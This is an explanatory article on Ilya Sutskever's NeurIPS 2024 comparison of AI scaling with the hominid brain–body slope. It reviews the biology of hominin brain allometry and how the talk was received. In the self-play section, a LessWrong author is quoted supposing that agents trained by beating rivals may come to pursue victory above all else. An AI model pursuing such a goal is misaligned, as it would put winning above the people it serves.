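# Ilya Sutskever's comparison of AI scaling with hominid brain size

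## What Sutskever said and showed at NeurIPS 2024

On 13 December 2024, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver that pretraining, the method behind most of the progress in language models until then, "will unquestionably end" because the stock of text it depends on has stopped growing. He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in which humans' extinct relatives follow a steeper line than other mammals. He suggested that hominids had evolved a second way to scale, so AI researchers could expect to find one too.

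Sutskever spent about two minutes on the graph in a talk of roughly seventeen minutes, which he gave to accept a NeurIPS Test of Time award. The award goes to work that appeared at the conference ten years earlier. In 2024 the organisers made an exception and chose two papers; Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, cited the "undeniable influence" of both. One introduced generative adversarial networks. The other, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, by Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, showed how to turn one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. A first network reads the sentence and compresses it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network produces the translation from that list.

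Sutskever had by then left OpenAI, which he had co-founded and served as chief scientist. He had taken part in the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and said within days that he regretted it, as Dastin (2024) recounted for Reuters in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. He had co-founded a new laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, earlier in 2024 and had seldom spoken in public since.

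### Pretraining, power laws and slopes

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of making a language model. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. Kylie Robison's report on the talk for The Verge, which Low (2024) reposted as *OpenAI Cofounder Says 'Peak Data' Reached*, lists the internet and books among the usual sources. Nobody has to label this text by hand, so developers can use nearly all they can get. Later phases turn the model into something like an assistant.

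AI models make smaller prediction errors when they are larger and have more data, and the improvement is regular enough for researchers to fit a curve to it. This curve, called a scaling law, relates a model's error to the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), the amount of data, or the compute (the total arithmetic used in training). The curve is usually a power law, and the line through the mammals on Sutskever's graph is also a power law. This shared mathematical form makes the comparison possible.

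A power law has the form y = a·x^b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, which is a straight line with slope b and intercept log a. Biologists have described brain and body mass this way for about a century, according to *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*.

*Hominid Brain Evolution* (Schoenemann, 2013) gives a line for the average mammal in which braincase volume in cubic centimetres equals 0.059 times body mass in grams raised to the power 0.76. (A cubic centimetre of brain weighs about a gram.) The table compares this line with two invented ones. The first has three times the mammal line's intercept and the same slope, and the second has the mammal line's intercept but a slope of 1.

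| Body mass | Average mammal, slope 0.76 | Intercept tripled, slope 0.76 | Same start, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 2.0 cc | 5.9 cc | 2.0 cc |
| 1 kg | 11 cc | 34 cc | 20 cc |
| 10 kg | 65 cc | 194 cc | 195 cc |
| 100 kg | 372 cc | 1,117 cc | 1,954 cc |

The values in the mammal column form a curve on ordinary axes. Their base-10 logarithms are 0.29, 1.05, 1.81 and 2.57, which rise by 0.76 at each step, so the points form a straight line on a log-log plot. Each tenfold increase in body mass multiplies brain mass by about 5.75. Tripling the intercept gives the animal three times the brain mass at every body size, which raises the line without changing its slope. With a steeper slope, the animal's advantage over the ordinary mammal grows with body mass.

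The two invented lines nearly coincide at 10 kg. Someone who found a single 10 kg animal with a 194 cc brain would know that its brain was unusually large, but not whether its kind had a new slope or only a higher intercept. Finding out would require measuring animals of several sizes. Sutskever's claim was about slope, and the distinction also applies to AI, where the line slopes down because it plots error. A better intercept cuts error by the same proportion at every scale, whereas a better slope means that each further tenfold increase in compute cuts error by a larger proportion than it did before.

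Logarithmic axes also make the relationship look tighter than it is. The correlation between brain and body size across mammals is about 0.95, yet Schoenemann notes that mammals of the same body size can differ at least tenfold in brain size. On a plot that runs from one gram to a thousand, a tenfold spread covers a third of the height and can still look like a narrow band.

### From the 2014 paper to "one internet"

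Several transcripts of the talk circulate, with small differences in wording but the same argument. The fullest, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, posted on the Chinese developer site CSDN in December 2024, keeps nearly every hesitation but also the errors of automatic captioning. For example, it has "computers growing" where Dastin has "compute is growing", which matches the slide behind Sutskever. The blog post *Pre-Training-Is-Dead* tidies the grammar and cuts the passage about the graph to a few sentences.

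Sutskever began with slides from his talk ten years earlier and reduced the old paper to three ingredients: a large neural network, a large dataset, and an autoregressive model, which predicts each piece of a text from the pieces before it. He then recalled why the team had believed this would work. Biological neurons are slow, so anything a person does in a fraction of a second must take few sequential steps. If artificial neurons are at least roughly like biological ones, a network with ten layers should be able to do it too. "You just take their connections and you embed them inside your" network, he said. The team settled on ten layers because that was what they knew how to train.

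That argument shows at best that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. Sutskever took the second part on faith in the old talk, whose concluding slide said that with a very big dataset and a very big network, "success is guaranteed". He called this arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis, and said that "if one is charitable" one could say it had proved right. The idea led to what he called the age of pretraining, the period of OpenAI's models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and of the scaling laws, for which he credited his former colleagues Alec Radford, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei.

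Sutskever said in passing that the best available learning algorithms "require as many data points as there are parameters", and that human beings still do better in this regard. This helps explain why a shortage of data would be so serious. If the data has to grow with the network, a fixed stock of data eventually limits the size of network worth training, however cheap computing becomes. He made a similar comparison in *Ilya Sutskever*, his 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

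Sutskever then said that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, "because we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI because it was "created somehow and now we use it". He said the field had reached peak data and that there would be no more. The CSDN transcript has "achieved" peak data, while *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, published by CEOInterviews, has "hit".

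Sutskever's forecast was milder than it sounds when cut to a headline. He said that pretraining "as we know it" would end, but also that the existing data would still let the field go quite far. He didn't estimate how much usable text exists or give a year in which it would run out, so his argument doesn't establish how soon the fixed supply of data would limit pretraining.

Sutskever listed what other people were already proposing for what might come next. The first proposal was agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own initiative, and he expected that "eventually something will happen" there. The second was synthetic data, text that models produce to train other models, though he said that working out what this means was a big challenge. The third was inference-time compute, the computation that a trained model spends on a single answer. His example was o1, which OpenAI had released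 that autumn and which reasons at length before it replies. He said, "Those are all very good things to do", and did not rank them.

### The graph

Sutskever then turned to "one other example from biology, which I think is really cool". Many years earlier, at the same conference, he had watched a speaker present a plot of mammals' body size against their brain size. The speaker said that everything in biology is messy, but that this was a rare case of a very tight relationship. Sutskever became curious and searched Google for the plot, and the image results included the one he was now showing.

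The horizontal axis gives body mass and the vertical axis brain mass, both in grams on a logarithmic scale. Sutskever emphasized the log scale and read out the marks, from 100 to 100,000 for body mass and from 1 to 1,000 for brain mass. He pointed to three groups: mammals in general; non-human primates, which he called "basically the same thing"; and hominids, the group he cared about. He described the hominids as close evolutionary relatives of humans, "like the Neanderthals", and perhaps *Homo habilis*, an early toolmaker that lived about two million years ago. Most specialists now call this group hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. The hominid points on the slide follow a separate line that is steeper than the others.

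The slopes for primates and for mammals in general are practically the same, as Sutskever said. Schoenemann's line for the average primate has an exponent of 0.77, against 0.76 for mammals. But the primate line is higher, and at 10 kg it gives a brain about 1.6 times as large as the average mammal's. Primates therefore seem to differ in intercept, and Sutskever passed over them because he was interested in a change of slope. He said that hominids "have a different slope on their brain to body scaling exponent", although strictly the slope is the exponent. The slide can't settle whether the fossils support this, which is a question for biologists.

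Sutskever credited only the search engine for the image, and the original publication has not been identified. Schoenemann's chapter contains a similar plot, with logarithmic axes, fossil hominins, and reference lines for the average mammal and the average primate. But it shows braincase volume, whereas the slide shows brain mass, and nothing connects the two plots. The missing source matters more than it would for a plot of living animals, because brains do not fossilise. Researchers infer their size from braincases, and they estimate body mass too. Without the original, readers cannot tell which specimens the steep line is based on, how their weights were derived, or how the line was fitted.

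### What he claimed for it

Sutskever concluded that "there is a precedent", an example of biology "figuring out some kind of different scaling", and that things can therefore be different. He said that what the field had been scaling until then was "the first thing that we figured out how to scale", and that "without doubt" the people working in it would figure out what to do next.

The graph, if accurate, supports the claim that a lineage can depart from a scaling relation that holds across a wide range of cases. When Sutskever said "without doubt", he made a much stronger claim, which nothing in the graph supports. He was expressing confidence in researchers, which his audience of researchers had other reasons to share or reject.

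Sutskever did not explain why hominin brains grew as they did, so he gave engineers no mechanism to copy. He also did not say which quantity in AI corresponds to the body and which to the brain, or when a similar change in AI would happen. He had discussed agents, synthetic data and inference-time compute about a minute earlier, but he did not say that any of them was the new slope. In his argument from slow neurons, he had said what to carry over from the brain to the machine, namely the connections, but he took only the fact that a change had happened from the hominin graph.

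Sutskever spent the rest of the talk on the longer term and did not return to the graph. He predicted systems that act as real agents, reason, understand things from limited data and are aware of themselves. "I'm not saying how, by the way", he said of these abilities, "and I'm not saying when". He also warned that the more a system reasons, the less predictable it becomes.

The first questioner asked whether other structures in human cognition were worth exploring for AI. Sutskever replied that biologically inspired AI was in one sense an enormous success, because all of deep learning is biologically inspired. But he said the inspiration had been "very, very, very modest", amounting to "let's use neurons", and that more detailed inspiration had been very hard to find. He didn't rule it out, and he encouraged anyone with a specific insight into something the brain does that AI doesn't to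 pursue it. He didn't cite the growth of the hominin brain as such an insight, though he had shown the slide about it a few minutes earlier.

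## Do human ancestors follow a different brain–body slope?

Biologists have compared brain scaling in hominins and other primates for about fifty years, and they have usually found a steeper slope for hominins. The latest fit, from April 2026, gives a slope of 1.27 for the genus *Homo* and 0.80 for living primates, so Sutskever's slide agrees with published work. It is less clear whether the steeper slope is a scaling rule, because it may partly reflect brains getting larger over time and the sample has only seven species.

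### Where 0.67 and 0.75 come from

The formula y = a·x^b relates brain mass (y) to body mass (x). The two classic values of b for mammals are 0.67 and 0.75, and each comes from a different idea of what determines brain size.

The first idea concerns surface area. An animal that doubles in length without changing shape has four times the skin and eight times the volume, so its surface grows as the two-thirds power of its volume. Schoenemann recounts that Harry Jerison proposed in 1973 that the brain builds a model of the world from sensory input, most importantly signals from the body's surface. If brain size were proportional to that input, it would grow as the 0.67 power of body size. Jerison later applied the argument only to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Cortical surface grows as the 0.91 power of brain size, and brain size as the 0.76 power of body size. Multiplying the two gives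 an exponent of 0.69 for cortical surface against body size, close to the predicted 0.67. The spinal cord is harder to explain this way, because it carries the nerve fibres between the body and the brain, yet its cross-section grows much more slowly than the two-thirds power of body size.

The second idea is that energy limits brain size. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a mammal's total energy budget grows as roughly the three-quarters power of its body mass. How close a species comes to the limit would depend on its way of life, which would explain why mammals of the same body size have brains of such different sizes. Schoenemann prefers this account because a large brain obviously needs a lot of energy, while nobody has explained why an animal's model of the world should become more complex as its skin area increases. But the two exponents are too close for the slope to show which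 idea is right.

Both slopes are below 1, so the brain makes up a smaller share of body mass in larger mammals. A slope above 1, as claimed for hominins, would mean that this share increases with body size.

### The steep line through *Homo*

David Pilbeam and Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1974 that brain size scaled differently with body size in *Homo* and the older, smaller-brained *Australopithecus* than in other primates. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues found support for this idea in *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (2021). They searched a family tree of more than 1,400 living and extinct mammals for places where the slope or intercept of the brain–body line changed, and divided the mammals into 30 groups with distinct lines. Of the 29 shifts, 16 included a change of slope. The largest increase in slope was in hominins, from 0.23 in the great apes to 1.10.

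Smaers and colleagues also examined why the slope changed. A fitted slope depends on how much each quantity varies and how closely the two are correlated. The variance in brain size is 6.45 times as large among hominins as among great apes, but the variance in body size is only 1.58 times as large. The hominin slope is steep because brain size varied widely while body size stayed within a fairly narrow range, which Smaers and colleagues connect with walking on two legs.

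Anthropologists at Western Washington University then added the two smallest-brained species of *Homo*, *H. floresiensis* and *H. naledi*. In *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026), published in the journal *Humans*, they fitted one line to seven species of *Homo*, with a slope of 1.27, and another to 224 living non-human primates, with a slope of 0.80. If body mass doubles, brain size is multiplied by 2^1.27, or about 2.41, on the *Homo* line and by 2^0.80, or about 1.74, on the primate line.

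The table compares the anthropologists' averages for the seven species, and for the two earliest hominins in their sample, with the brain size their primate line predicts.

| Species | Age (million years) | Body mass | Braincase volume | Primate line predicts about | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.40 | 46 kg | 300 cc | 390 cc | 0.8 |
| *Australopithecus anamensis* | 4.09 | 57 kg | 368 cc | 460 cc | 0.8 |
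| *H. habilis* | 1.82 | 37 kg | 609 cc | 330 cc | 1.9 |
| *H. erectus* | 0.96 | 62 kg | 949 cc | 490 cc | 1.9 |
| *H. floresiensis* | 0.39 | 30 kg | 417 cc | 280 cc | 1.5 |
| *H. heidelbergensis* | 0.29 | 61 kg | 1,282 cc | 490 cc | 2.6 |
| *H. naledi* | 0.27 | 42 kg | 545 cc | 370 cc | 1.5 |
| Neanderthals | 0.08 | 88 kg | 1,410 cc | 650 cc | 2.2 |
| *H. sapiens* (fossil) | 0.04 | 65 kg | 1,469 cc | 520 cc | 2.8 |

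The two earliest species had brains of about the size expected for a primate, or a little smaller. The change came after hominins had split from chimpanzees, and the anthropologists date it to roughly 3 million years ago. They suspect it involved faster growth before birth. So the claim that "hominids have a different slope" is too broad, because the first hominins followed the primate pattern.

### How much seven species can show

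With the same averages, the slope varies widely depending on which two species are compared. The slope between two species is the difference in the logarithms of their brain sizes divided by the difference in the logarithms of their body masses. It is about 1.53 from *H. habilis* to fossil *H. sapiens*, and about 0.97 between the two species that Sutskever mentioned, *H. habilis* and Neanderthals. From *H. erectus* to *H. heidelbergensis*, the brain grew by a third while the body got slightly lighter, so the slope is almost meaningless.

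Refitting the line without one or two of the species has a similar effect. The slope rises to about 1.47 without Neanderthals and falls to about 1.04 without *H. floresiensis* and *H. naledi*. It stays above 0.80 in both cases, so there is better support for a slope above 0.80 than for any exact value.

The statistical uncertainty is wide too. The F statistic reported for the *Homo* line (33, with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom) implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 1.84 for the slope. Smaers and colleagues give 0.74 to 1.46 for their eleven hominins. Both intervals include 0.80. The Western Washington anthropologists found a significant difference when they compared *Homo* with the other primates directly, but they used ordinary regression, which treats related species as independent data points. Smaers and colleagues allowed for shared ancestry and found slopes of 0.23 to 0.67 for other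 primate groups. These slopes all fall below the hominin interval, which is better evidence that hominins are unusual than the contrast with 0.80.

Neither interval accounts for errors in the fossil data. Different methods of estimating body mass from bones give different results. The body mass for *H. heidelbergensis* comes from a single estimate, and the Neanderthal average comes from six. If Neanderthals averaged 80 kg instead of 88 kg, the slope from *H. habilis* to Neanderthals would be 1.08 instead of 0.97.

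In *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals*, the anthropologist John Hawks raised a related objection to the 2021 analysis by Smaers and colleagues, which had concluded that hominin brains grew while bodies shrank. Hawks checked their data and found averages for only a handful of species, which happened to line up that way. He thought the pattern would probably disappear if the data included more species and the variation within each, and he doubted that any simple pattern holds across all hominins. The 2026 study addressed part of this objection by adding two awkward species and still found a steep line, but it also fitted that line to species averages.

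### A curve in place of the mammal line

Sutskever's contrast also depends on there being an ordinary mammal line from which hominins depart. Willemet (2013) argued in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* that mammals have no universal exponent because each group has its own. A newer analysis also finds that the single straight line is wrong, but it finds much less variation among groups.

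In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, three biologists added a squared term to the usual equation:

log y = log a + b·log x + c·(log x)²

The slope at any body size is then b + 2c·log x. Data from 1,504 mammal species give an estimate of −0.019 for c. Because c is negative, the slope falls as animals get larger, and it is about 44% lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest. This one curve fitted the data far better than a model with a separate straight line for each order, such as rodents or carnivores. Many apparent differences between groups are therefore effects of size. A straight line fitted to a group of large animals is shallow because those animals all lie on the flatter end of the curve.

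In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (2025), the same three researchers, Baker, Barton and Venditti, found nearly the same curve across 4,679 species, from insects to whales. For a sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg and the curve predicts about 7 kg, while the real figure is about 7.8 kg. They traced the curve to a pattern within species. Larger individuals tend to have larger brains, but this tendency is weaker in species with large bodies. When they included this pattern in a model of 376 vertebrate species, the curve across species disappeared.

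This counts against treating the "very tight relationship" as a straight line, and it casts doubt on many of the slope changes that Smaers and colleagues reported. But it doesn't explain the hominin slope. Hominins are large primates, so the curve predicts a shallower line for them, but the fitted line is steeper. The groups in the two curve analyses were mostly orders, families and larger divisions, so a good fit across those groups does not rule out a separate slope for a handful of hominins.

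After accounting for the curve, relative brain size still changed along the human branch at 23 times the background rate for mammals. Because this rate measures how much change took place in a given time, either a new slope or a rising intercept could produce it. Other branches also changed quickly, with the one leading to Temminck's mouse reaching about 21 times the background rate and the one leading to living elephants about 16. Primates were already unusual before hominins appeared. Their brains grew along more than 80% of the branches of their family tree, while their bodies grew along fewer than 65%, a trend that lasted for over 55 million years.

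### A scaling rule, or growth over time

A line fitted to species living at the same time shows how brain size varies with body size, but a line fitted to successive species also reflects everything else that changed between them. *H. sapiens* had 1.78 times the body mass of *H. habilis* and 2.41 times the brain. At the ordinary primate slope of 0.80, the larger body accounts for a factor of 1.58. The remaining factor of 1.52 could come from a steeper slope or from a rise in the intercept over 1.8 million years with no change of slope, and these two species fit both explanations equally well.

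Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tried to separate the two. They gathered 285 braincase measurements and 431 body-mass estimates from fossils spanning about 7 million years, and ran their models on a thousand versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates, body masses and species labels. They split each predictor, body mass and time, into the species average and each individual's difference from that average.

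Within a species, brain size increased over time, but heavier individuals did not have larger brains. Differences between species were strongly linked to body mass and not to time. Brain size also increased faster within more recent species. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* likewise found that hominin brains diverged at an accelerating rate from the size predicted for other primates.

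So the hominin line does not mean that a larger body brings a larger brain. Puschel and colleagues think that brains grew within each species over time, and that increases in body mass when new species arose helped to preserve the gains. In fairness to the slide, the link between body and brain size is also weak within species of macaques, baboons and apes, and among living people, although primates as a whole still form a good line. Two small, late species, *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis*, count against time alone as the explanation. Both lived within the last half million years, yet they fall near the lower end of the *Homo* line, where their small bodies would put them. If brains had grown with time in every lineage, both species should have had larger ones. They may equally belong to lineages in which brains grew little, or shrank, and the fossils do not yet show which.

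Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, describes the change as a jump. He plotted how far hominin brains exceeded the size expected for primates against the time since the split from chimpanzees. The australopithecines stayed within the range of other primates, and a steep rise began with *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago, somewhat later than the Western Washington group's date. Dunbar calls it an "explosive increase in brain size without corresponding changes in body size". Such an increase moves hominins upwards on a plot of brain against body size, which fits a higher intercept better than a new exponent.

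Dunbar proposes that group size drove the increase in brain size. In his account, larger groups protected early *Homo* as it moved into open country with more predators, but keeping track of many relationships took a larger brain, and a diet with more meat helped supply the energy for it. His statistical support comes from pairs of living primates, among which the only causal order that passed his test ran from group size to brain size and then to body size. That is suggestive, but it is a correlation among living species, and fossils do not show group size. Dunbar acknowledges two studies that found no link between brain size and group size, but argues that they tested constraints on brain growth instead of the pressures that favoured it.

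### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain looks much less unusual when its size is compared with its number of neurons instead of with body mass. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, called it "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". By her count, it has about 86 billion neurons. Primates pack more neurons into a given brain volume than other mammals do, and humans follow the primate pattern. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the cortex has the volume expected for the number it contains. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate. The total number of neurons is remarkable, at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan, according to the review *The significance of the subplate for evolution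 and developmental plasticity*.

Hominins could have had a steep brain–body line and still followed the same rule as other primates for how brain size increases with the number of neurons. On this reading, brain size for a given body size changed because our ancestors escaped a limit on how many neurons they could supply with energy.

Neuron counts also show how little can be inferred from brain mass alone. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but that 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Smaers and colleagues warn that relative brain size can also mislead. A polar bear's brain is twice as large as that of a California sea lion of about the same body mass, yet the sea lion devotes 3.6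 times as much volume to regions associated with higher cognition, relative to those for basic functions.

Calling the human brain "scaled-up" leaves out changes in its proportions. Schoenemann notes that several parts are much smaller than expected for a primate brain of its size. The primary motor cortex is about a third of the expected size and the primary visual cortex about 60%. Since the cortex as a whole is as large as expected, other parts of it must be larger than expected. The neuron counts are good evidence against a special human rule for the brain's overall composition, but weaker evidence that only size changed.

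### Which parts of Sutskever's statement hold

Sutskever was right that the hominin lineage departed from the primate pattern, if the claim is limited to about the last 3 million years, which excludes the earliest hominins. He was roughly right that other primates follow the mammalian slope, if a single line is used to describe them all. The relationship he presented as a tight straight line is a curve with a wide spread around it, but correcting this doesn't make hominins any less unusual.

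Sutskever's claim that hominids have a different scaling exponent is plausible but not established. The fits support it, and the two small late species of *Homo* are the strongest evidence for it. But a rising intercept would explain much of the same evidence, and few of the species have enough fossils to distinguish between the two explanations.

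## How the slide was reported, interpreted and criticised

The graph of brain and body mass drew little attention. Most reporters wrote about the shortage of data and the unpredictability of reasoning systems, and critics mostly disputed whether the data had run out. A post on the forum LessWrong gave the fullest interpretation in May 2025. Its author took the slide as a hint that Sutskever was working on self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with copies of themselves or with each other. Six months later, in a long interview, Sutskever called self-play "too narrow" and did not mention the graph.

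### From a precedent to a forecast

The Verge gave the comparison two short paragraphs and a picture of the slide. Kylie Robison's article, which Low reposted, says that hominids show "a distinctly different slope" and that AI "might similarly discover new approaches to scaling". The word "might" is weaker than Sutskever's "without doubt". The article contains two small errors. It says that Sutskever cited research, though he credited only a Google image search, and it describes the slope as that of the "brain-to-body mass ratio". The graph plots brain mass, not the ratio, which would slope downwards for ordinary mammals.

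Dastin's Reuters story left out the graph and led with Sutskever's warning that reasoning makes AI less predictable. It illustrated the warning with the 37th move DeepMind's AlphaGo played in a game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised experts. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* took the same angle. The angle was sensible for a news story, since the graph was a short aside.

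Some writers who covered the graph gave it a larger meaning. In *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, an article for the trade site Maginative, McKay wrote that evolution had "found novel pathways for cognitive development". The graph shows brain weight and includes no measure of cognition. Although it shows brains getting bigger, McKay also oddly concluded that the next breakthrough might come from new approaches instead of bigger models.

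The blog post *Astounding talk by Sutskever* (2024), written two days after the talk, makes claims that Sutskever did not. It moves from "We are different" to "But so is AI", and then to "evolution on steroids", in which a few years of engineering achieve what took evolution billions of years. Sutskever made no claim about speed, and the graph has no time axis. The post also says that researchers "were right to equate an artificial neuron with a human neuron". Sutskever only assumed that the two are roughly similar, and he called AI's debt to biology very modest.

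### The self-play interpretation

*An observation on self-play* (2025) starts from the slide's weak connection to what came before and after it in the talk. Its author noticed that the slide looked like the closing slide of a 2017 talk on self-play that Sutskever gave at the same conference. The hominids Sutskever named aloud in 2024, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals, also matched labels on the older diagram.

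In 2017 Sutskever offered an explanation for the growth of hominin brains. Once people lived in complex societies, he said, the threat to their survival was "less the lion and more the other humans". Being slightly more intelligent than the rest of the tribe helped someone gain or keep a high position, so natural selection favoured intelligence. Rivals' descendants also became more intelligent, so the selection continued. Sutskever called the result an "intelligence explosion on a biological timescale", and joked that "there exists at least one paper in science" to support the idea.

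The AI counterpart was self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against its equals. OpenAI had trained agents this way to play the video game Dota 2, and others to wrestle and defend a goal in simulated physics. The opponents improve as the agent does, so the task gets harder at the same pace, whereas an agent has little more to gain from a fixed set of problems once it can solve them all. The rules can stay simple while the strategies become complex, and the matches supply the training data.

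The LessWrong author connected the two talks through self-play, which turns compute into data, the ingredient that Sutskever said in 2024 had stopped growing. The author therefore suggested that the hominid slide pointed to self-play, and that Sutskever might be pursuing it at his new company, Safe Superintelligence. The author also offered some circumstantial support, including Sutskever's remark about a "different mountain to climb" and his prediction that AI would become self-aware, but called the idea "a fairly romanticized hypothesis".

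A reader commenting on the post cited an early OpenAI email, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, as further evidence of Sutskever's views. The email calls self-play "a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and a way for researchers to get "something out of nothing". It compares the agents to a group of children, who challenge one another whatever their level.

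The email and the 2017 talk are good evidence that Sutskever once took self-play very seriously and linked it to human evolution, but weak evidence of what he meant in 2024. In 2024 he left out a mechanism he had already presented at the same conference. He may have wanted to keep his plans private, or he may have stopped believing in it. The resemblance between the slides is consistent with either explanation, and also with him reusing a picture he liked.

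The biological half of the argument is also shaky. Robin Dunbar's account of hominin brain growth is social too, but in it predators pushed early *Homo* into larger groups, so a threat like the lion matters a good deal. Competition within a tribe would also reward a larger brain at any body size. Brains would then grow over time, which is easier to describe as a rising intercept than as the new slope Sutskever pointed to.

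On AI, the post's author concedes that self-play has produced superhuman results only in closed settings such as games, and that there is no proof the skills transfer as those of language models do. The author also considers self-play dangerous, because agents that learn by beating others may come to pursue victory above all else.

In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why nobody had publicly proposed self-play that works with language models. Sutskever said self-play had interested him "because it offered a way to create models using compute only, without data", as the LessWrong author had guessed. But he said its older form develops only certain skills, such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought it had "found a home" in related methods, such as rewarding one model for finding mistakes in another's work. He also suggested agents that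 see what their rivals are trying would look for a different approach, which could make AI systems less alike.

This answer counts against the idea that plain self-play was the new slope. It doesn't rule out some broader form of competition between agents, and Sutskever declined to describe his company's main ideas.

### What the critics attacked

*Pre-Training-Is-Dead* says the talk met "a lot of opposition" in December 2024, and that the success of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and the boom in agents proved Sutskever right within three months. Those developments showed that methods beyond pretraining could work, but not that pretraining had reached its limit, which was the claim most opponents disputed.

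Logan Kilpatrick of Google was among those who objected that human data had not run out. On this view, mainly written text is scarce, while developers still have a great deal of video and other material to use, and robots could one day collect far more. The point about robots weakens Sutskever's argument more, because "we have but one internet" does not account for data that machines gather from the physical world. It remains unclear how much such data, or the abundant video, would improve a model's reasoning.

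Another objection dates from a month before the talk, when Reuters reported Sutskever's view that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sceptics replied that he had left OpenAI before it trained its first model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that one disappointing training run would prove little anyway. They wanted several laboratories to try at that scale and fail before anyone spoke of a plateau.

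The harshest criticism of the NeurIPS talk's biology came in November 2025 from a commentator reviewing the Patel interview, who drew on the talk for examples of what they considered fanciful theorising. The commentator objected that Sutskever's argument from slow neurons to a ten-layer network treats an artificial neuron as the computational equal of a biological one, which nobody has shown. They compared the reasoning to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called greedy reductionism, the rush to explain something complicated in terms that are too simple for it.

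The objection is fair, but it understates how much Sutskever had hedged. If a single biological neuron computes as much as a small network, ten layers of artificial neurons are not enough, however well the connections are copied. Sutskever said in the interview that human neurons may "do more compute than we think" and that this could make human-like learning harder to build. But the hominid graph does not depend on treating the two kinds of neuron as equivalent, and the commentator did not discuss the graph.

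A second commentator, also responding to the interview, complained that Sutskever admits nobody knows how to build the systems he describes, yet talks as though someone certainly will. The complaint applies at least as well to the words "without doubt", which he said after showing the slide.

Almost no criticism of the slide has been published. No biologist or neuroscientist appears to have responded to it in print, although researchers in those fields still dispute the slope of the hominin line in their journals. The AI researchers who objected to the talk argued about data. The lack of criticism does not show that experts accept the comparison, since most of them had no particular reason to notice it.

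### Vinyals's reply and the return to research

The most prominent contradiction came from Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at Google DeepMind and one of Sutskever's co-authors on the 2014 paper. When Google released its model Gemini 3 in November 2025, Vinyals credited improvements in both pretraining and the training that follows it, in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in a Bluesky thread. "Contra the popular belief that scaling is over", he wrote, the team had "delivered a drastic jump". He said that he, Sutskever and Le had discussed this belief in their "NeurIPS '25 talk", but he must have meant the 2024 award talk, because the 2025 conference had not yet taken place.

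Kellogg took the post as evidence that Gemini 3 was a much larger model than its predecessor. The thread also cites a finding by the testing company Artificial Analysis that, among models with public weights, larger ones tend to score higher on factual accuracy. Gemini 3 did very well on that measure, but this is indirect evidence of its size, and Vinyals does not say in his post how much of the improvement came from size, more data or a better method.

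Vinyals had a good answer to anyone who thought pretraining was finished in 2025. Sutskever's position was harder to refute, because he had said existing data would still take the field quite far. Vinyals was also not replying to the hominid slide, which Sutskever had used to argue that scaling would continue in another form.

In the Patel interview, published a week after the release, Sutskever acknowledged that Google seemed to "have found a way to get more out of pre-training", but he still expected the data to run out. He divided AI's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and said that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said that these years were approximate. In November 2024, however, he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform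 everything, though he agreed that it would make a difference.

He came closest to the idea behind the slide when he said the field had already moved "from one type of scaling to a different type of scaling", from pretraining to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. That sounds like the second line on the graph, but he immediately added "I wouldn't even call it scaling", because the model's long attempts use a lot of compute and teach it relatively little. He cared about whether developers could use their compute more productively. Patel had asked what relation might replace the power law in pretraining, and Sutskever did not name one. He said later that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and would keep improving without becoming what he was looking for.

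Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever's company therefore has a better chance if success depends on a new idea than if it depends on having the largest computer. He answered that rivals must spend much of their compute on serving customers, and that important ideas had needed little compute: the image-recognition network AlexNet, which he co-wrote, ran on two graphics chips. The argument is reasonable, though a smaller laboratory would be expected to make it. Vinyals's employer, which can afford very large training runs, has the opposite interest.

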